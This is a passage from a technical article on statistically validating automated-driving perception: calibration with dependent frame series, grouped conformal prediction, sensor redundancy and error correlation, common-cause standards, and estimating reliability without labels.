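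*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied wrappers to the classification of blood cells. The calibration data contained 2,294,156 measured events, nearly all of them single cells, but came from only 33 donors. If errors depended only on the donor, 33 donors without errors would justify an upper bound of 13% on the error probability at the study's 99% confidence level. Most cell errors surely have other causes, but 33 donors still provide limited evidence about how often the classifier errs on a new donor's cells.

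One of their features resembles the ratio in the traffic-sign study. For each cell, it measures how many similar cells from the same blood sample got the same class. Combined with a feature that measures how densely such cells cluster, it gave the best estimates for natural killer cells, which were harder to classify than the other subtypes.

### Counting series

The simplest way to get independent cases is to keep only one frame from each series, such as the tenth. This wastes data, but the standard formulas then apply. If the data contain augmented copies, the engineer keeps only one frame per recorded sign.

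Resampling uses all the frames. For 392 calibration series, the engineer

1. draws 392 series at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some occur twice and others not at all,
2. calculates the error rate over all frames of the drawn series,
3. repeats this many thousands of times, and
4. takes the value that 99.9% of the results stay below.

Drawing whole series preserves the dependence within each one. In the 90/10 example of clear and degraded approaches, 392 series of ten frames would typically give an upper bound of about 11.0% on the average error rate of 8%, while treating the 3,920 frames as independent would give 9.3%. If the data include augmented copies, each draw has to take a recorded sign together with all its copies.

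Resampling fails in a leaf without errors because every draw gives an error rate of zero. For such a leaf, the formula above is safer, with n set to the number of signs.

The unit also affects the error rate if series differ in length. Suppose half of all approaches last 10 frames, with 20% of frames misread, and the other half last 90 frames because the car waits near the sign, with 2% misread. The error rate is 3.8% over all frames, but 11% if each approach has the same weight. An engineer who wants to know how reliable a reading is on the next approach needs the 11% figure. Groß and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting every series to ten frames.

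### Conformal prediction by group

Conformal prediction, which supplied the prediction sets discussed under the fusion rules, can also count each series as one case. To form a 92% interval around a distance reading, the ordinary form of conformal prediction adds and subtracts the error size that about 92% of the calibration errors do not exceed. Its guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Frames from several approaches break this condition because frames from the same approach resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

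*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) solves this for grouped data, such as pupils in school classes. With K calibration groups, the method gives each group a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its members. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error that stands in for the new group. The margin is the smallest error size at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. For a random member of a new group, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. If no two groups have errors of exactly the same size, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1). With 392 series and a target of 92%, the true coverage is therefore between 92% and 92.5%.

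With few groups, the placeholder can make the interval infinitely wide. This happens when the total weight of the finite errors, K/(K + 1), is less than 1 − α. A guarantee of 92% therefore needs at least 12 series, and one of 99.9% needs at least 999, however many frames each series contains.

The method also requires the members within each group to be exchangeable, which the frames of an approaching sign are not. If the engineer shuffles the calibration frames, the guarantee applies only to a randomly chosen frame of a new approach. Coverage could still be 86% for distant signs and 98% for near ones. If the car decides at a fixed point, using one error per series, measured at that point, is better. To cover all ten frames at once, the engineer can take the largest error in each series and apply ordinary conformal prediction to these. The whole series then stays within the margin with 92%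 probability, and only the series need to be exchangeable.

All these guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets, and the coverage achieved with any one set varies. With one error per series and a target of 92%, the standard deviation of that coverage is about 1.4 percentage points for sets of 392 series and about 4 points for sets of 33. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, address the problem of small calibration sets for models used in science and engineering.

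Lee and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee, which limits the average squared miss probability to α², whereas the ordinary guarantee limits only the average miss probability to α. By the formula for a hidden condition, the average square is the probability that two measurements of the same object are both missed. Under the stronger guarantee, joint misses are therefore no more likely than they would be if misses were independent and occurred at rate α. However, the guarantee requires independent repeated measurements under identical conditions, and successive camera frames don't satisfy this. The intervals also become wider where the model fits poorly.

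An uncertainty wrapper gives a probability for one class and conformal prediction gives a set of classes, so the two suit different uses. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) compared them in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* and found the wrapper's probabilities better calibrated. For prediction sets, a combination of both methods adapted best to the difficulty of each case.

### Learning from the current series

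Newer methods use more of the sequence. Ahmed, Schmoeller da Roza and Mata (2025), in *Temporal Multimodal Probabilistic Transformers for Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained an ensemble of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of data from several sensors and the car's controls. The system forecasts how far the car will stray from its lane and outputs a variance, which the researchers calibrate after training. Such a network can learn patterns that four hand-made features miss, such as errors that begin when the car enters a tunnel. However, it has no leaves for an expert to check. If the calibration data consist of overlapping windows from a few drives, the number of windows also overstates the evidence, just as the number of frames does.

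*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the grouped method to a new group that already has a few observations. The new group is incomplete, so it isn't comparable with the finished ones. To correct for this, the method takes the calibration groups with more observations than the new group has so far, picks one at random, removes it from the calibration data and assigns its size to the new group. Half of the early observations are then used to adjust the prediction to the new group, and the rest join the calibration data. The 1 − α coverage guarantee still holds, and the intervals can be narrower because they reflect the new group.

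For a car, this would mean learning during an approach that the camera currently overestimates distances by a metre. But the method needs the true values of the early observations. In a household survey, one of the uses Mallick and colleagues have in mind, the agency has these values for the households it has already interviewed in a district, whereas a car that has read a sign three times does not know whether the readings were right. The method also assumes that the observations within a group are independent once the group's distribution is known.

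## Redundancy claims and the test data they require

The 392 calibration signs in the traffic-sign study could justify an error bound of 1.7% at best. Safety targets for automated cars are far stricter, for example one safety-relevant perception error in ten million hours. If a car drives T hours without an error, the upper limit on its hourly error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/T. Demonstrating this target therefore takes about 30 million error-free hours, which is more than three years of continuous driving for a fleet of a thousand cars.

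If two channels fail independently, redundancy can reduce the test data needed to show a low failure rate. When each channel fails in one drive out of ten thousand, both fail in the same drive once in a hundred million. Showing the individual rate takes about 30,000 drives per channel, while testing the combined rate directly takes about 300 million.

### The developers' case

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, estimates that validating a sensing system without further assumptions takes over a billion hours of driving. It proposes building the system from independently engineered subsystems and validating each one separately.

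The argument doesn't need perfect independence. It requires errors to be "one side c-approximate independent", which means that two subsystems may fail together more often than independence implies, but at most c times as often. Suppose three subsystems vote, and each fails with probability p in any given hour. By the earlier bound for a majority of three,

P(majority wrong) ≤ 3cp².

For a target of one failure in a billion hours, each subsystem can fail at most once every 55,000 hours if c = 1, and once every 173,000 hours if c = 10. Because the joint failure rate is proportional to p squared, increasing c tenfold only about triples the testing required.

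By the ratio formula for two outputs, c equals 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p, so with failures this rare, c = 10 allows a correlation of only 0.00005. At ρ = 0.01, each subsystem can fail at most once in 30 million hours, and showing this takes about 90 million hours of testing. That is much less than the 3 billion hours of a direct test, but far more than the 165,000 hours needed if failures were independent.

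*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes a similar argument for two channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and LiDAR. The goal is an average of ten million hours between sensing failures that could make the car break its safety rules. The paper considers ten thousand hours per channel sufficient, which it compares to driving two hours a day for ten years. Reaching ten million hours with a single system would take 10,000 years at that pace, with no software updates, because each update would restart the validation.

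Multiplying average times between failures is only meaningful if we also know how long failures last. If each channel fails at rate λ and every failure lasts for a time t, independent failures overlap at a rate of about 2λ²t. With one failure per ten thousand hours in each channel, one-second failures overlap about once in 180 billion hours. One-hour failures, which snow on a sensor might cause, overlap about once in 50 million hours. Independent channels would easily meet the goal in both cases. But if one in a thousand of each channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other channel, these shared causes alone produce a joint failure about every ten million hours.

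### Three sensors under a majority vote

Berk and colleagues calculated the effect of correlation for three identical sensors, each with one safety-relevant error in ten million hours. The sensors measure every 0.05 seconds, and the system fails when at least two of them err in the same cycle. If errors are independent, the system fails 4.2 · 10⁻¹⁹ times per hour.

A correlation of just 0.00001 raises the rate to about 3 · 10⁻¹² per hour, roughly seven million times higher. The factor is so large because the probability of an error in any one cycle is only about 10⁻¹². At this correlation, the three sensors together still fail about 33,000 times less often than one sensor does.

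Berk and colleagues also worked backward from a limit of one system failure in ten million hours to calculate how long each sensor must drive without an error. They required a 95% probability that the sensor's error rate is low enough, starting from almost no prior knowledge about that rate. Their paper gives the test hours for correlations of 0, 0.0001 and 1. The other rows below follow from its beta-binomial model.

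| Error correlation ρ | Tolerable errors per sensor | Error-free test hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One in 20 hours | 40 |
| 0.0001 | One in 3,100 hours | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | One in 300,000 hours | 570,000 |
| 0.1 | One in 2.6 million hours | 5.1 million |
| 0.44 | One in 7.8 million hours | 15 million |
| 1 | One in 10 million hours | 19.2 million |

At ρ = 0.44, using three sensors instead of one reduces the required testing by less than a quarter. The 40-hour test in the top row would also be a poor one in practice. Berk and colleagues distribute the test hours according to the local weather, and in their example it snows 5% of the time, so a 40-hour test would include two hours of snow. That is hardly enough to show how the sensors behave in snow.

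These test lengths apply only if no error occurs. After one error in 19.2 million hours, the 95% limit on the sensor's error rate doubles, and the sensor no longer meets the target rate. Engineers also have to fix the length of the test in advance, because stopping when the results look good biases the estimate.

Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that a system meets the target. Suppose only 20% of the systems that manufacturers submit meet the target, and a conventional test at the 5% significance level passes half of those that do. Berk and colleagues calculate that roughly 30% of the systems that pass would miss the target.

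### From trillions of images to millions, and back

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images it would take to show that a perception system is safer than human drivers. They started from the 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres in Germany in 2019, or one per 250 million kilometres. Their most favourable estimate has four steps:

- One labelled image for every ten metres gives 25 billion images.
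- Reaching 95% confidence, if no failure occurs, multiplies this by 3.
- Making automated cars ten times safer than human drivers multiplies it by 10.
- Allowing perception to cause only half of the remaining deaths multiplies it by 2.

The result is 1.5 trillion images. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that several of the factors in this calculation are guesses, and their least favourable estimate is about 15,000 times higher.

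With two independent channels, the favourable figure falls to about 52 million images, including separate test images for each channel. With three, it falls to 1.5 million. These reductions depend on the unit chosen, as with the hours above. Gottschalk and colleagues used failure probabilities per kilometre, so two channels count as failing together if both fail within the same kilometre. If we count failures per ten-metre image instead, the same formula gives 5.2 million images for two channels, because both are less likely to fail by chance within a shorter stretch.

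A correlation of 0.01 removes most of the benefit of a second channel. When one channel fails, the other also fails in about 1% of cases, so the second channel reduces the number of test images required by a factor of only 100, to 15 billion. Separate test sets and stricter confidence levels for each channel raise this to 37 billion. Even at the lowest correlation in Gottschalk's experiments, a second channel would have reduced the data by a factor of ten at most.

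### Why a low correlation is as hard to prove

An engineer could still try to support the redundancy claim by measuring the correlation between the channels' failures and showing that it is low enough. Suppose the first channel fails in a share p of frames, and the second channel also fails in a share s of those frames. Both then fail in a share s · p of all frames. A safe system must keep s · p below some tolerable probability.

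To show that the share of joint failures is at most s, the engineer needs about 3/s failures of the first channel with no failure of the second among them. Each failure of the first channel takes 1/p frames to find on average. The total number of frames is

(3/s) · (1/p) = 3/(s · p).

This is exactly the number of frames needed to test the joint failure probability directly, so measuring the correlation saves no driving. Gottschalk's favourable case tolerates one joint failure in 500 billion frames. Two ways of dividing this between the channels give the same total:

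| Failures of the first channel | Tolerable share of joint failures | Failures to collect | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 5 billion frames | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 trillion |
| One in a million frames | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | 1.5 trillion |

A more reliable channel can be allowed a higher correlation with the other one, but it takes longer to produce failures. Gottschalk and colleagues reach nearly the same result from the standard error of a measured correlation, which is about 1/√N after N frames if the true correlation is zero. For two nearly independent channels, the standard error has to be about as small as p, so N has to be at least about 1/p², which is again one divided by the tolerable joint probability.

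The engineer can still label fewer frames, because only those in which the first channel fails matter. But someone has to find those frames, and comparing the two channels reveals a failure only when they disagree, so it misses the cases in which both make the same mistake.

Another approach is to measure the correlation on frequent errors, such as small position errors or misses in heavy fog, and assume it also holds for rare ones. A few hundred errors may then be enough. But the assumption is doubtful, because copulas that agree on frequent errors can give very different probabilities for rare joint errors.

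### Common-cause models and standards

Reliability engineers have used the beta-factor model to account for shared failures since the 1970s, originally in nuclear power plants. The model divides each channel's failures into independent ones and a share β with a common cause that disables all channels at once. If each channel fails at rate λ, the system fails at a rate of about βλ, because independent failures rarely coincide. For two channels with rare failures, β is nearly equal to the error correlation.

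IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, includes a checklist for estimating β, which gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. For two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, these values imply a joint failure every 100,000 to 1 million hours. The 2020 argument for combining cameras with radar and LiDAR requires 10 million hours between joint failures. A third channel would not help in this model, because the common cause disables it too.

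When engineers have no data on joint failures, they use a beta factor (β) to avoid claiming that the joint failure rate is as low as the product of the two individual rates. But they judge β from a checklist of items such as separate cabling, different technologies and maintenance. The checklist was written for hardware and has no item for shared training images, so the usual range of β may be too optimistic for two neural networks.

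ISO 26262, the safety standard that covers malfunctioning electronics in cars, requires an analysis of dependent failures. Engineers list possible causes that could make supposedly independent parts fail together, such as a shared power supply, clock or software library, and show how the design prevents or controls each one. The standard lets them split a strict safety requirement into two less strict ones only if the parts that fulfil them are sufficiently independent. The analysis is mainly qualitative. It can identify a shared clock, but it doesn't give a value for ρ or cover causes that nobody thought of.

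Fog and gaps in training data mostly fall under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to components that use AI. When two networks back each other up, an analysis of shared causes of failure should cover their images and labels as well as their power supply.

ISO 21448 also gives an example of how to derive a test distance, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*. In the example, an emergency brake must not activate without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions, apply a safety factor and use the Poisson distribution to convert the result into a test distance.

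The Poisson distribution assumes that the events are independent. This is reasonable if engineers count a whole run of wrong frames as one event, but a fleet can still produce dependent events. If a certain type of steel bridge triggers the brake in every car, driving a million kilometres on routes without such bridges will not expose the problem. Repeating the same routes also adds little new evidence.

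Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce this kind of road testing, including redundancy. They concluded that engineers must analyse or model how independent the channels are, and that the benefit of redundancy depends heavily on the system. None of the alternatives they examined could fully replace driving on real roads.

### From missed frames to a crash

Another approach counts only errors that can cause harm. *The missing link* presents a safety argument that divides the probability of a crash into parts that engineers can each estimate. Its example is a car with a LiDAR detector approaching a stopped vehicle. The probability of a crash is at most the product of three numbers: how often the situation occurs, how likely a dangerous series of misses is in that situation, and how likely such a series is to end in a crash.

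As in the similar scenario earlier, a crash requires at least 14 missed frames, and braking lasts at most 55 frames. The researchers measured the detector's single-frame miss rate and used the binomial distribution to calculate the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames. They did this separately for ordinary and crowded scenes.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
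| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of a dangerous series | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

Crowded scenes make up about 4% of situations but contribute almost 90% of the calculated risk. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in these scenes, but the upper limit on that rate is high because there were only 67 crowded frames. More test data would therefore help most for crowded scenes.

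The final bound is 2.2 · 10⁻⁷ per frame, which allows about one crash in 125 hours of driving at ten frames a second. The bound is deliberately cautious because it assumes a stopped vehicle at every intersection and a crash after every dangerous series. Even so, it is far above one failure in ten million hours.

The binomial distribution also assumes that misses in successive frames are independent. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector is likely to keep missing once it has missed them. Suppose the detector misses the same one car out of every hundred in every frame. The measured miss rate in ordinary scenes could still be 5.2%, but a dangerous series of misses would occur in at least 1% of cases, almost 900 times the calculated probability. The researchers propose separate formulas for ordinary and unusual cars, which requires engineers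 to know how common unusual cars are.

### Estimating reliability without labels

Because labelling is expensive, Berk and others later studied how to estimate a sensor's reliability from its agreement with redundant sensors, without knowing the true state of the scene. Cars could then collect evidence during everyday driving.

A simple version with three sensors shows how this can work. Suppose each sensor reports whether there is an object ahead, their errors are independent, and each is wrong less than half the time. If two sensors have error probabilities p₁ and p₂, they disagree when exactly one is wrong, with probability d₁₂ = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). This rearranges to

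1 − 2d₁₂ = (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂).

The three pairs of sensors give three such equations for three unknown error probabilities. Solving for the first gives

(1 − 2p₁)² = (1 − 2d₁₂)(1 − 2d₁₃) / (1 − 2d₂₃).

If all three sensors have an error probability of 0.08 and their errors are independent, each pair disagrees in 14.7% of cases, and the formula returns 0.08. With an error correlation of 0.44, each pair disagrees in only 8.2% of cases. The formula then gives an error probability of 0.043, about half the true value, because agreement on wrong answers lowers the estimate as much as agreement on right ones. If the sensors always fail together, they never disagree, and the estimated error probability is zero.

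More unlabelled driving does not correct this, because it only measures the rates of disagreement more precisely. The engineer has to get the correlation from another source, or label a random sample of the cases in which all the sensors agree. Unlabelled driving is therefore useful for finding the weaknesses of a single sensor, such as a radar that disagrees with both the camera and the LiDAR near guard rails, but it can't establish how often all the sensors are wrong together.
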